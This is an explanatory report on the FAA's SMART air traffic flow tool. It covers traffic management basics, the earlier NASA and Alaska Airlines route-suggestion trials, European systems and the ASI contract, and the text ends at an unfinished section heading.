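# SMART, the FAA's AI tool for managing US air traffic

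## How US air traffic is managed and where SMART fits

SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories) is software that forecasts congestion in US airspace and recommends changes to the routes and times of flights. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the country's air traffic control, began using it around Washington, D.C., on September 21, 2026. On November 10 the agency announced that it was extending SMART to the airspace of all 22 of its en route centers, which handle aircraft between airports, as Ryan reported in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (2026).

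SMART makes recommendations for traffic flow management, which matches the number of flights to what airports and airspace can handle by delaying some flights and rerouting others. People make the decisions, and air traffic controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. AOPA's *Traffic Flow Management*, a guide from the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, describes the aim as preventing too many airplanes from being in the same place at once.

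### One flight, from schedule to landing

Months before an afternoon flight from Boston to Reagan National Airport in Washington, the airline's planners choose departure and arrival times that suit its business. The route, cruising speed and altitude then have to meet those times at the lowest cost, according to *Initial Validation of a Simulation System for Studying Interoperability*, a paper by Windhorst, Zelinski and colleagues on a NASA-led team. On the day of the flight, a dispatcher at the airline checks the winds and weather, chooses a route and fuel load, and files a flight plan with the FAA. Dispatchers are licensed and share legal responsibility for the flight with the captain.

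The flight now counts toward the traffic the FAA expects over the next few hours, which traffic managers monitor. Some work at the Air Traffic Control System Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia, which covers the whole country, and others work in traffic management units inside the en route centers, each covering one region. If they expect more arrivals at Reagan National around five o'clock than the airport can handle, they may give the Boston flight a later takeoff time or a different route while it is still at the gate. The dispatcher then has to recalculate the fuel, request a better time or route, or cancel the flight.

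On a flight from Boston to Washington, controllers in the Boston tower clear the aircraft to taxi and take off. Soon after takeoff, they hand it to approach control, a radar facility that handles climbing and descending traffic around a large city. Approach control passes it to Boston Center, one of the 22 en route centers, and it then goes to New York Center and Washington Center. Each center divides its airspace into sectors, each handled by one controller or a small team. The flight crosses several sectors, and controllers hand it over at every boundary. Near Washington, approach controllers line the aircraft up with other arrivals, and the tower at Reagan National clears it to land.

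### Keeping aircraft apart and managing the flow

A controller directs individual aircraft and looks minutes ahead. If two airliners are converging over New Jersey, the controller tells one of them to turn, climb or slow down. A traffic manager looks hours ahead and manages the number of flights. If 50 flights plan to land in an hour at an airport that can take 35, controllers can't fit them all in by turning aircraft, so a traffic manager has to arrange for 15 to arrive later.

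The two jobs depend on each other. Good flow management keeps a controller from having more aircraft than one person can follow. When it fails, the controller still has to keep the aircraft apart by slowing them, lengthening their paths or putting them in holding patterns, which delays flights and burns extra fuel.

Some public descriptions of SMART have blurred the line between managing traffic flow and keeping individual aircraft apart. Travel Tomorrow quoted Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy as saying on April 17, 2026, that a controller would get a notice to change one flight's path slightly and "deconflict it" an hour and a half or two hours ahead, compared with 15 minutes now. Taken literally, this means controllers would separate aircraft much earlier, but it is hard to see how they could. An airliner at cruise covers about seven and a half nautical miles a minute, and controllers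 at those altitudes normally keep aircraft at the same level five nautical miles apart. A forecast made 90 minutes ahead that is off by a single minute therefore cannot reliably show whether two particular aircraft will come too close.

Duffy's remark makes better sense if "conflict" means too many flights needing the same airspace or runway at the same time. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford used the word that way two months later, when he spoke of thousands of "scheduling conflicts" that end up as delays in the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the press release that announced the contract for SMART. The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, leaves separation with controllers.

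### Demand and capacity

Demand is the number of flights due to use an airport or sector in a given period, and capacity is the number it can safely handle. Traffic managers have to forecast both, and capacity is often harder to forecast because it changes with the weather.

After one aircraft lands, the next must wait until the first has left the runway and the turbulent air behind it has died away. Windhorst and colleagues treat that wait as a fixed interval, which sets the runway's maximum rate. An interval of one minute allows 60 flights an hour, and 90 seconds allows 40. Real intervals vary with the size of the aircraft, since a small jet needs more room behind a heavy one.

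Low cloud is a common reason for a longer interval between aircraft. On a clear day, pilots can see the aircraft ahead and follow it fairly closely. Flying magazine lists the loss of that visual separation among the things that push airports and sectors to their limits, along with weather in general and airline over-scheduling, which raises demand. A closed runway cuts capacity more abruptly. An airport that normally lands aircraft on two runways may lose half its arrivals until the closed one reopens.

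The number of aircraft a sector can handle depends mostly on how much its controller can attend to at once. Thunderstorms reduce that number by making part of the airspace unusable and by filling the radio frequency with pilots who want to go around them. When too few controllers are on duty, a supervisor may merge two sectors under one controller, who cannot handle as many aircraft as two could. According to the FAA's *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026*, the agency can respond to a staff shortage by reducing the number of aircraft, requiring overtime, or combining the two.

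### The tools traffic managers already have

Traffic managers had tools for this long before SMART. The strongest is the ground stop, which prevents every flight that meets a given criterion from taking off until the facility that ordered the stop releases it. The FAA's *ENR 1.9 Air Traffic Flow Management and Airspace Management*, part of the agency's official guide for pilots, gives as examples all departures to San Francisco and all departures that would enter one named sector. A ground stop overrides every other measure and usually comes with little or no warning, so the FAA tells its staff to look for alternatives first. It can also cover the whole country, as one did in November 2026. A contractor working on a network problem inadvertently triggered that stop, according to Bedford in *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (Chappell, 2026).

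A gentler measure is the ground delay program, in which the Command Center gives each flight to a congested airport an arrival slot, then subtracts the flying time to get a takeoff time. Suppose the Boston flight was due to take off at 3:45 and land at Reagan National at 5:00, but low cloud has cut the airport's arrival rate. The flight gets a slot at 5:45. The trip takes an hour and a quarter, so the new takeoff time is 4:30, and the passengers spend the extra 45 minutes in Boston. Waiting on the ground is cheaper than circling near Washington, and no controller has to look after the aircraft in the meantime. An airspace flow program uses the same method, but its slots are for crossing a constrained area of sky, such as a gap in a line of storms.

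Spacing requirements apply to aircraft already in a stream of traffic. The National Business Aviation Association's *tools used for traffic flow management* defines "miles-in-trail" as the number of miles required between aircraft that leave an airport, pass a point or follow a route. Washington Center might ask New York Center to deliver flights 20 miles apart. At 420 knots, that spacing allows 21 aircraft an hour, compared with 42 at 10 miles apart. To create those gaps, New York Center may in turn ask Boston Center for wider spacing, so a restriction near Washington can hold an aircraft at a gate in New England.

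A reroute moves a flight onto a different path. If storms block the usual route down the coast, traffic managers can send Boston–Washington flights inland over Pennsylvania. The detour burns more fuel and adds flights to sectors that already have traffic. A reroute that relieves one overloaded sector can therefore overload another, unless someone checks the forecast for every sector along the new path.

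### Why delays spread through the day

A short loss of airport capacity can delay flights for hours afterward. Suppose 55 flights an hour are due to land at an airport that can normally take 60, and bad weather cuts the rate to 40 for two hours. When the weather clears, 30 flights are waiting. The airport can take only five extra flights an hour, so it needs another six hours to clear the backlog. Recovery is slower when airlines schedule flights closer to the airport's normal capacity.

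Aircraft then carry the delay to other airports. An airliner on short routes flies several legs a day with perhaps 40 minutes on the ground between them. If it reaches Washington 45 minutes late, it probably leaves late for Charlotte, and it may still be late that evening at an airport where the weather has been clear all day. Crews add to the delays because they change aircraft and can legally work only a limited number of hours.

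Airlines report the causes of late flights to the federal government under five headings: the airline's own problems, extreme weather, security, a late incoming aircraft, and the "national aviation system", which covers air traffic control, heavy traffic and ordinary bad weather. Better flow management can directly reduce national aviation system delays and should also prevent some late incoming aircraft, but it cannot prevent delays caused by a broken part or a missing crew.

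### How much traffic, and how many controllers

The FAA (2026) counted more than 17 million flights in 2025, or about 47,000 a day, its busiest year in more than 15 years. The busiest day was July 17, with 56,676 flights. Airlines account for roughly half of the year's flights, and private, business and military flying makes up much of the rest. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics counted 8.775 million airline departures in the 12 months to July 2026, up 0.4% on the year before, while passenger numbers fell 0.7% to 840 million. Operations at airport towers rose 1.4% in 2025, the fifth annual increase in a row, according to the FAA's review of the year. Traffic is still 16% below its peak in 2000.

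The FAA is short of controllers. In April 2026 it had about 11,000 fully certified controllers and another 4,000 in training, against a target of 12,563, according to the workforce plan. In September 2025 the en route facilities had 4,362 certified controllers for a target of 5,068, and the towers and approach controls had 6,331 for a target of 7,495. Overtime has covered part of the shortage. It cost $53 million in 2013 and $259 million in 2025, and the FAA considers recent levels far beyond reasonable use.

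The size of the controller shortage depends on the staffing target, which is disputed. The target was 14,633 until May 2026, according to The Star's *FAA cuts air traffic controller staffing target* (2026). The FAA would be about 3,600 certified controllers short of that target and is about 1,600 short of the new one. Flying's *FAA ATC Workforce Plan Highlights Challenges in Ending Shortage* had put the gap under an earlier plan at 3,000 to 3,500.

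Most of the change in the target comes from the staffing model's availability factor, which is roughly how many controllers the FAA must employ for each one it needs at work, after allowing for leave, training and other duties. The FAA lowered the factor from 2.14 to 1.87. If the target scales with the factor, that alone would lower it from 14,633 to about 12,800.

The agency defends the lower staffing target by saying that controllers spend only about four hours of an eight-hour shift handling traffic, down from 4.7 in 2008, and that better scheduling could raise this above five. The FAA (2026) promised that the plan would "erase the longstanding staffing shortage". Flying reported that the controllers' union had no part in drawing up the plan and disputes the model. Both sides may have a point about scheduling, but a lower target does not add controllers, and the extra hour per shift has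 not yet been achieved.

The FAA hired 2,235 trainees in fiscal 2026, according to *FAA Reports Record Controller Trainee Hiring* (Ryan, 2026). It also expected to lose 1,711 people that year, including many trainees who fail or leave. New hires need two to three years to certify, so for the next few years traffic managers will have to keep matching traffic to the number of controllers available.

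### The FAA's diagnosis of delay

When the FAA announced the SMART contract in June 2026, it attributed much delay to the way it handles information. It wrote that the current air traffic system has little ability to predict how the timing of flights, a storm or a closed runway will affect later traffic, and that large amounts of available airspace go unused. "We react to, rather than predict, these constraints," the agency wrote, adding that bottlenecks affect traffic across the country. Weather, airport capacity and other data are kept in separate systems, so staff have to combine them from numerous screens and spreadsheets.

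Another problem, according to the SMART fact sheet, is that airlines and the FAA often plan from different data and on different timelines. They may discover a conflict between their plans only when the aircraft is at the gate, taxiing or already in the air.

Windhorst and colleagues, who were studying a different system, made the same criticism as the sales pitch, that the FAA changes flight plans only when it starts a formal program, which can be well after someone first detected the problem. The airline often hears about the change close to departure and has few options left, such as flying at a loss or canceling.

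However, traffic managers already do more than react. In a ground delay program, they assign arrival slots using forecasts of demand and capacity hours ahead. The problem the FAA describes is better understood as forecasting that is late, patchy and hard to share. In its announcement, the agency did not estimate how much delay comes from scattered data and how much from storms, full runways and missing controllers, which no forecast can remove. An earlier warning of a thunderstorm helps only if managers can send flights elsewhere or have them leave at a better time.

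### SMART as a planning layer

SMART is part of a larger purchase, Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS), which is to be the Command Center's new core technical system. FMDS combines flight plans, airline schedules and live aircraft positions to estimate traffic and capacity across the country, and managers at the Command Center will use it to adjust schedules and routes. SMART, an enhancement within FMDS, uses the same data to look for congestion before flights depart and suggests different routes or times that would avoid it.

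The FAA calls SMART a "planning layer" that works alongside its existing systems. Radar displays, radios, handovers between sectors, ground stops and ground delay programs all stay as they are. The agency hopes to add a single forecast, shared by its staff and the airlines and updated as conditions change, so that they can agree on a route or departure time while they still have options.

It is less clear how far ahead that forecast will reach. In April, Duffy spoke of an hour and a half to two hours, but according to the June announcement, the two systems would find delays and free airspace "days, weeks, and even months in advance". These are different tasks. Forecasting months ahead means checking whether airlines have scheduled more flights than an airport can take on an ordinary day, which hardly depends on the weather, while a forecast two hours ahead may depend almost entirely on it.

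At either range, a forecast affects flights only if someone acts on it. SMART's recommendations pass through the Command Center to the facilities that handle the airspace, whose managers accept or reject them, as Pope explained in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route centers* (2026). If they accept, the Boston flight gets a new route or takeoff time, much as it might have before SMART. Controllers then keep it safely separated from other aircraft.

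## Earlier trials of software that recommends routes

Software that suggests better routes and leaves the decision to people existed before SMART. NASA tried such software with American Airlines from 2012, Alaska Airlines has used it since 2020, and Eurocontrol, the organization that manages traffic flow across most of Europe, offers it to airlines. In the two US trials, people used only a fraction of what the software found.

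### NASA's Dynamic Weather Routes

A dispatcher has to file a flight plan about 45 minutes before the aircraft leaves the gate. Storm forecasts are uncertain, so the planned route usually goes well around the weather, and FAA traffic managers leave similar margins when they send a group of flights along a standard detour. An hour later the storm may have moved, but on a bad day dispatchers and traffic managers rarely have time to check whether each flight still needs its detour.

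NASA's Dynamic Weather Routes searched for shorter routes for aircraft already in the air. Every 12 seconds, it updated a list of flights that could save five minutes or more, and an alert sounded when a flight was added. To find them, it picked out flights with a large bend in their remaining route and searched for a more direct path to a point farther along the flight plan, with at most two turns on the way. It allowed for wind and avoided forecast storms. The display also showed how crowded the sectors along the new path would be, but the software left it to the user to decide whether to reject a route for that reason.

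*Operational Evaluation of Dynamic Weather Routes at American Airlines* (McNally, Sheth and colleagues, 2013) describes the first three months of the trial, from July 31 to October 31, 2012, in which the software's advice went to the airline. The trial covered American's flights in the airspace of Fort Worth Center. A coordinator at the desk that deals with the FAA looked at each suggestion, changed it if necessary, printed it and carried it across the room to the dispatcher in charge of the flight. If the dispatcher agreed, the crew received the new route by data message and, if they accepted it, asked the controller by radio to approve it. American had agreed not to request any route that would enter an overloaded sector within 30 minutes.

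Most of the potential savings disappeared along the way:

| Stage | Flights | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|
| Software found a shorter route | 637 | about 5,270 (potential) |
| Airline staff evaluated it | 156 | about 1,200 (potential) |
| Airline staff accepted it | 71 | 470 (potential) |
| Flight got a new route that NASA could trace to the software | 11 | 78 (estimated actual) |

The largest loss came at the first step, where the airline left three-quarters of the suggestions unreviewed because it didn't have enough staff. Users accepted 45% of the suggestions they reviewed. The other 55% weren't all judged to be bad, because they include suggestions for 67 flights that users closed without recording a verdict. When users rejected a route, it was usually because it cut across the stream of arrivals into Dallas, conflicted with a standard reroute the FAA had in force, passed too close to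 a storm or crossed a crowded sector. NASA later changed the software to flag flights under an FAA reroute and to avoid narrow gaps between storms.

Delay also reduced the time saved, because the aircraft kept flying the old route while people discussed the new one. One user noted that a flight's saving had shrunk from 2.9 minutes to 1.2 by the time the change took effect. Another flight got its new route in under a minute and kept nearly all of a 23-minute saving.

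McNally and colleagues estimated the 78 minutes by comparing the flying time on each flight's old route just before the change with the time on its new route just after. This is a reasonable way to measure the time a reroute saves, but it can't show whether the flight would have got a shortcut anyway, since controllers hand them out every day. In one episode in the trial, four American flights left Dallas about 15 minutes apart on the same westbound detour. The coordinator accepted similar shortcuts for all four, which would have saved 7 to 10 minutes each, but no dispatcher was available to request them. Fort Worth Center gave one flight almost the same shortcut on its own initiative, saving 7.6 minutes, and the other three flew the long way. If dispatchers had been available and all four requests had gone through, this method would have counted four reroutes as benefits of the software,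 although it would have made a difference to only three flights.

The savings grew as American used the software more. NASA's *Dynamic Weather Routes*, which reports two years of results, put the actual savings from January 2013 through September 2014 at 3,290 minutes on 526 flights, or a little over six minutes each. Forty-eight of those flights saved at least 15 minutes. Dispatchers had become more willing to accept the software's suggestions, but getting air traffic control to approve them was still hard. In *Improving Operational Acceptability of Dynamic Weather Routes*, Evans, Sridhar and McNally found that dispatchers accepted 65% of the suggestions they reviewed. Only 40% of the accepted suggestions, or about one in four of those reviewed, led to a time-saving route change within the next half hour, and in most of those cases controllers had altered the route first.

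NASA estimated that flights in the Fort Worth area could have saved about 100,000 minutes in 2013, beyond what they already saved through shortcuts. The trial's figure of 3,290 minutes was lower partly because the trial covered only one airline, which didn't use the tool all the time. Even so, the estimate was a poor predictor of the airline's actual savings.

Two other comparisons come closer to measuring the software's own effect. According to the two-year results, American's flights saved about 20% more than other airlines' when the tool was in use. *Dynamic Weather Routes* (McNally, 2013), a presentation at FAA headquarters, reported that on big storm days American's flights saved 10% more when staff used the tool than when they didn't. Neither comparison was randomized. American's flights may differ from other airlines', and staff may have used the tool on days when it had more to offer.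 Still, a gain of 10% to 20% over ordinary practice is probably a fairer summary of the trial than any total of minutes saved.

Borchers (2014) analyzed 752 flights for which the tool's advice was accepted and found that most of the potential savings in 2013 came from direct routes in clear weather, even though the tool was designed for storms. Much of the benefit probably came from noticing that a detour was no longer needed.

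NASA finished handing the technology to the FAA in September 2016. It then built a successor, Multi-Flight Common Route, and transferred it in December 2017. This tool moved several flights onto one shared path, so that controllers would get a single new stream of traffic instead of a series of unusual requests. In an example that Bilimoria (2021) presented, nine flights saved a total of 53 minutes. NASA's *Air Traffic Management Technology Demonstration* shows that the intended users had also changed, to traffic managers at the en route centers and the Command Center, the kind of staff who now receive SMART's recommendations. NASA's project had ended by 2021, according to the trade publication Air Traffic Management. In 2026 the FAA complained that its staff still worked from numerous screens and spreadsheets, which suggests that these tools had not given them a common picture of the traffic.

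### Alaska Airlines and Flyways

In the second case, Air Space Intelligence (ASI), which now holds the FAA contract for SMART, first built a product called Flyways for Alaska Airlines. Kwon, a journalist writing for Aerospace America, traces it to 2018, when Alaska's head of corporate development, Pasha Saleh, invited ASI's founders, who had been working on self-driving cars, to the airline's operations center in Seattle. They found about 100 dispatchers there, each planning some 20 flights and searching as many as 19 browser tabs for weather and airspace information. ASI spent the next two years developing the software with the dispatchers.

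Flyways is used mostly at an earlier stage than NASA's tool was, while a dispatcher is still planning the flight. It shows wind, weather, traffic and airspace restrictions on one display and alerts the dispatcher when a different route looks better. Alaska Air Group said in 2021 that the system covered every scheduled and active flight in the US and looked more than eight hours ahead. It learns from past conditions, from what dispatchers chose to do in them, and from the reasons dispatchers must give when they reject a suggestion. ASI filters some of this data because software that learned only to imitate dispatchers would not improve on their decisions.

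Alaska Airlines ran a six-month trial of Flyways from mid-2020 on a small part of its normal schedule. The software found a better route 64% of the time, according to Popular Science's *Alaska Airlines is using artificial intelligence to craft flight plans*. Kwon reports that dispatchers accepted 32% of its suggestions. If both figures cover the same flights, about one flight in five got a new route. Alaska signed a multiyear contract that began in January 2021.

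All the savings figures come from Alaska Airlines, which reported that the trial's routes were 5.3 minutes faster on average than those its dispatchers had drawn up, and that the trial saved 480,000 gallons of fuel. An aircraft can fly only one of the two routes, so the figures for at least one of them must be estimates. The reported fuel saving was less than a thousandth of the 750 million gallons a year that the airline burned before the pandemic (Fortune, 2021).

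Alaska put its savings for January to September 2022 at 2.7 minutes a flight and a total of 6,866 metric tons of carbon dioxide. The time saved per flight was about half that in the trial, possibly because the skies were unusually empty in 2020, which made direct routes easier to get. The carbon dioxide saving corresponds to about 720,000 gallons of fuel. The aircraft Alaska mostly flies burn very roughly 800 gallons an hour, so the airline saved about 900 hours of flying. At 2.7 minutes each, that is only about 20,000 flights. Alaska now flies that many in two weeks, so the average can't apply to its whole schedule and presumably covers only the flights where a dispatcher took the advice.

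*The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) reports Alaska's latest claim, that it saves roughly a million gallons of fuel and tens of thousands of hours in the air each year. The fuel figure fits the rate for 2022, but at 800 gallons an hour, a million gallons is only about 1,250 hours of flying, so the hours are at least eight times too high. Perhaps the time saved was meant to be in minutes, since 1,250 hours is 75,000 minutes.

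Flyways saves Alaska a little over 0.1% of its fuel on these numbers. Jayant Mukhopadhaya, a researcher at the International Council on Clean Transportation, told Kwon that the airline's figures were about what one would expect and that the reduction was "not huge". He also called route improvements low-hanging fruit because they cost little compared with new aircraft or new fuels. That seems right, since a million gallons of jet fuel is worth a few million dollars a year and the airline can save it without buying any aircraft.

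Dispatchers were skeptical at first. Bret Peyton, who runs Alaska's network operations control, told Rose that it took a while to persuade them that Flyways was an aid to their decisions and wouldn't "run rogue and make weird decisions". They accepted it fairly quickly once they saw results on their own flights. Saleh told Kwon that Alaska also made clear to the dispatchers' union from the first day that the software wasn't meant to remove jobs. This is management's account, and dispatchers might tell it differently, but it is plausible because a dispatcher could try a suggestion on one flight, see the result the same day, and refuse the next one just by giving a reason. Early success can also make people check less carefully, a danger known as automation bias.

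ASI went on to sell to Delta and United, and it also works with the US Army and Air Force.

### What Europe has

Michael McCormick, a former FAA airspace manager who now teaches at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, says that no other country has a working AI air traffic tool like SMART. Ortutay and Funk (2026) report his claim in *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system*. They add that Eurocontrol is testing a system, which they don't name, and that several manufacturers are building prototypes.

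Europe is a good place to check the claim because Eurocontrol's Network Manager does roughly the same job there as the Command Center does in the US, and it also deals with a lot of congestion. It handled an average of 35,133 flights a day in June 2026, according to Eurocontrol's *Network Operations Report* (2026). Flow management delayed those flights by a total of 3.1 million minutes, an average of nearly three minutes per flight.

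The Network Manager already has software that recommends routes. *Flight Efficiency* (2024), Eurocontrol's guidelines for airlines, describes the Group Rerouting Tool. After Eurocontrol accepts a flight plan, the tool reprocesses it at set intervals, using the latest winds, closures and flow restrictions. It builds alternatives with a path-finding algorithm and from a catalogue of routes that airlines have used before. It then converts flow delay, flying time, distance, fuel and airspace charges into a common unit and adds them up.

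Suppose an airline sets the cost of a minute of delay at 50 units and a minute of flying at 40. An alternative route adds six minutes of flying but avoids a 20-minute delay on the ground. The extra flying costs 240 units and avoiding the delay saves 1,000, so the longer route saves 760 units overall, before counting fuel and charges.

By default, any flight can receive such an offer. Airlines can sign up to set the tool's weights according to their own priorities. To use an offered route, an airline has to check it and file a new flight plan. Eurocontrol's computers confirm that each route is valid, but its staff don't review the routes, and the guidelines warn that these are "not recommended routes by NM", meaning the Network Manager. SMART's recommendations go instead to the FAA's own traffic managers. The guidelines describe path-finding rules and a route catalogue but don't mention machine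 learning.

Eurocontrol uses machine learning in forecasting. Its control center at Maastricht handles high-altitude traffic over Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and northwestern Germany. To decide when to split or merge sectors, the center's flow managers need to know how many aircraft are coming. Flight plans are an imperfect guide because aircraft take off late, take shortcuts or skip a sector. *Deep-Learning Based Reduction of Uncertainty in MUAC's Operational System* (Belkoura, 2021) describes a project to predict the routes aircraft would actually fly, up to six hours before they reached the center's airspace. Santurbano said in a keynote on Maastricht's work that the center had added improved traffic prediction to its flow-management tool, which the German control center at Karlsruhe now also used. A separate Maastricht project, ARGOS, is meant to resolve conflicts between individual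 aircraft automatically, a controller's task that is outside SMART's role. The keynote listed ARGOS as still under development.

Other European work covers smaller parts of the problem. Cramet's *AI for the Aviation Network* (2024) lists Eurocontrol projects on flight prediction, airport curfews and the effect of weather on traffic flow. In Britain, NATS's *The future is now* describes an AI tool that simulates demand and capacity for one airport at a time. The Air and Space Academy's *Fixing Europe's air traffic system* describes AI that predicts bottlenecks and suggests flight paths across the continent as a future possibility that a shared data system would enable.

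Whether McCormick's statement is true therefore depends on what counts as "like SMART". Europe has automatic route suggestions for flights across the continent, and Maastricht uses machine-learning forecasts daily. Europe doesn't seem to have combined the two in one system that advises traffic managers for the whole network, so McCormick is probably right about Europe if "like SMART" means a system that does both. Confirming the statement for every other country would also require checking China, Japan and Singapore, among others.

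### From one airline to the whole airspace

Skeptics doubt that software built for airline dispatchers will work for the entire US airspace, Rose reports. Alaska Airlines flies about 1,500 flights a day, and the FAA handles about 47,000. The bigger difference is that an airline wants the best result for its own flights, while the FAA has to share scarce airspace among competitors.

Software can settle a conflict between two flights of the same airline fairly easily, because the airline bears the cost whichever flight is changed. Kwon describes two dispatchers sitting across from each other who each plan a flight into Boston, unaware that both will arrive at the same time. Flyways shows them both flights, and one dispatcher can adjust.

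Recommending routes is harder when the flights belong to competing airlines. Suppose a line of storms leaves one gap, in a sector that can take 18 aircraft every 15 minutes, and 12 are already due in the next 15. Airlines A, B and C each have four more flights on a detour around the storms. Going through the gap would save 12 minutes for each of A's flights, 8 for each of B's and 4 for each of C's.

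A's software counts 12 flights due in the sector, adds its own four and gets 16, which is under the limit. B's and C's software get the same answer at the same time. All 12 rerouted flights head for the gap, and 24 aircraft arrive in a sector that can take 18. Controllers have to slow some of them down or turn them away, and the delay spreads to the 12 flights originally planned through the sector. Each airline picked the best route for its own flights and checked it properly. Forecasting every airline's traffic, as Flyways does, only partly solves this, because a forecast made from filed plans doesn't include the changes that other airlines are about to make. In its guidelines, Eurocontrol tells airlines to check, before switching to a suggested route, that the delay on it hasn't grown.

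NASA's trial gives some idea of how serious this is. McNally and colleagues looked at 83 routes that American Airlines staff had accepted. For ten flights, the accepted route was due to go through a congested sector but the path the aircraft flew did not. For eight, the reverse was true, and for the other 65 it made no difference. That is reassuring, but only one airline was requesting routes, and it had promised to avoid sectors that would soon be overloaded.

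The two-year results suggest a larger benefit. NASA calculated that congestion would fall by 19% to 38% if every flight took the software's routes instead of the usual storm detours. Standard detours put many flights on a few paths, and individual shortcuts can spread them out again. No one has tried this with real traffic, but the calculation suggests that crowding is mainly a risk where the open airspace is narrow, as in the example above, and less of a risk when a storm has passed and left room for everyone.

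A national authority can also lift a restriction for everyone, which no airline can do. During NASA's trial, American's staff noticed from the software's suggestions that a storm had moved east of an FAA reroute that was still in force. They phoned the Command Center to ask it to cancel the reroute, and one of them estimated that this saved later flights 40 to 45 minutes of detours. That call may have saved more than half as much time as the 78 minutes NASA could trace to individual reroutes over the three months.

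But a system that tracks all the traffic still has to allocate the space. In the example, operators want to send 12 more aircraft through a sector that has room for six.

| Rule for the six places | A's flights | B's flights | C's flights | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest saving first | 4 | 2 | 0 | 64 |
| Two for each airline | 2 | 2 | 2 | 48 |
| First to ask (C, then B) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 32 |

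The first rule saves the most time but gives C nothing. If C's routes usually offer smaller savings, C will lose nearly every time and will have good reason to complain that the FAA is helping its competitors. An equal split saves 16 fewer minutes. First come, first served favors the airline with the fastest software. Minutes may also be the wrong measure, because four minutes on one of C's flights could decide whether 30 passengers make their connections, and the FAA wouldn't know that unless C told it. In ground delay programs, the FAA avoids judging between airlines by assigning slots in the order of the original schedule, regardless of how much each flight would gain.

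## The competition and the $875 million contract

On June 22, 2026, the FAA announced that it had chosen ASI, whose Flyways software Alaska Airlines already used, to build SMART. The contract is worth $875 million over 12 years, according to Reuters' *US FAA taps ASI for software overhaul to improve flight schedules* (2026). That amount also covers FMDS, the larger traffic-flow system that SMART is part of. The FAA had been surveying the market for FMDS since 2020, but the public learned of SMART only in April 2026, five months before traffic managers began using it.

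### The system that FMDS replaces

FMDS is the replacement for the Traffic Flow Management System (TFMS), the software that traffic managers use to plan and carry out ground delay programs, reroutes and similar measures. When the FAA (2025) invited companies to replace TFMS, Bedford said its technology was decades old and hard to maintain. According to the FAA's *Flow Management Data & Services (FMDS) Program Overview* (2022), some of TFMS's dozens of separate programs duplicate each other, and its main site, in Atlantic City, struggles when demand is highest. If that site fails, the FAA has to start up a backup in Oklahoma City that can do only part of the work.

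| | TFMS | FMDS, as planned in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | One full site and a reduced backup | Two full sites, one on each coast, sharing the load |
| Applications | 13 desktop and 44 web | 1 primary and 6 supporting |
| Development | One vendor, one large package at a time | Several vendors, with frequent small releases |

Much of FMDS is a like-for-like replacement for TFMS. The FAA's public description of the program, *Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS)*, describes its scope as equivalent to the requirements already set for TFMS. The main change traffic managers would notice is a single application that shows traffic, weather and the restrictions in force. The 2022 plan left newer ideas to a second round of spending on "enhancements", a word the FAA now also uses for SMART.

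The purchase went slowly. In 2023 the FAA still intended to get FMDS through an existing contract with General Dynamics Information Technology. Congress required the replacement by law in 2024. In *User Feedback-Informed Interface Design for Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS)* (2024), Abdulhak, Carvette and colleagues from the University of Michigan and Delta Air Lines called the design of a user interface "a key technical gap".

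In September 2025 the FAA opened a "vendor challenge", which AIN's *FAA Challenge Seeks ATC Flow Control Program Development* (2025) described as a new approach meant to speed up the purchase. The FAA's notice, *Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS)* (2025), gave companies 16 days to respond. By June 2026, the agency had combined FMDS and SMART in one award.

### Three companies compete for SMART

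The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, reported on April 17, 2026, that the FAA was "quietly developing" SMART and that Bedford was personally in charge. Palantir, Thales and ASI were competing to build the tool, which might be working in some form by the end of the year. Duffy publicly acknowledged the project for the first time that same day.

The bidders differed greatly in size. Palantir, a US data-analysis company with large military contracts, expected revenue of about $7.2 billion in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Palantir, Thales, and a startup are competing* (2026). Thales, a French aerospace and defense company, has supplied the FAA for decades, and more than 99% of the instrument landing systems at US airports use its equipment. ASI had just over 150 employees in April, according to The Air Current's *FAA close to picking ASI over Palantir, Thales* (2026). But ASI's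 Flyways was already close to what the FAA wanted.

Daleo's *Get SMART* reports ASI's claim that its Flyways software manages more than 40% of US air traffic. The figure is more plausible as a share of airline flights. It can't be a share of all the flights the FAA handles, because 40% of those would be about 19,000 a day. Airlines fly only about 24,000 a day in total, and ASI's best-known customers, Alaska, Delta and United, operate far fewer than 19,000. "Manages" is also too strong a word, because dispatchers can turn down the software's suggestions, as Alaska's did about two-thirds of the time in the airline's trial.

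### What the FAA and the bidders promised

At a conference in Washington on April 21, Frank Matus of Thales, one of the bidders, told Flying Magazine (*FAA Developing ATC Tech to Predict the Future*, 2026) that the FAA wanted to forecast weather and traffic from six months ahead down to a few hours before a flight. The agency would first look for clashes in airline schedules, then check which sectors might become overloaded during the day and rebalance the traffic. He expected this to reduce the number of ground delay programs.

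Bedford went further, saying the FAA could organize traffic before airlines "publish schedules and sell tickets" instead of putting everyone in the same lanes. He expected shorter flights and lower fuel use. But airlines choose their own schedules unless the FAA limits them, as it does at some crowded airports. That same month, Reuters reported, it ordered airlines at Chicago O'Hare to cut 300 daily flights. SMART might show earlier where such limits are needed, but someone would still have to decide whose flights to cut.

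Matus also said that SMART was "not about the safety-critical air traffic management function" that controllers perform. Nick Daniels, president of the controllers' union, agreed that it was for planning and that people would keep separating aircraft. He called the union a partner in the project, but said controllers should stay skeptical "until it's actually in our hands". *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence* (Ogozalek and Pawlyk, 2026) reports that Thales and ASI described SMART's role similarly and that Palantir declined to comment.

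This description of who does what is accurate, but mistakes in SMART could still affect safety. A bad forecast could lead managers to send too many flights into one sector and leave its controller with more aircraft than expected. The sales language also changed after the award. In *DOT awards AI contract for air traffic control modernization*, Pawlyk (2026) reports that an unnamed person familiar with ASI's systems, speaking on a press call about the award, called the software "an entire new central nervous system" for US airspace and said it would make flying safer. Fewer overloaded sectors would probably help safety a little, but the FAA had mostly talked about shorter delays.

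### The award and the autumn start

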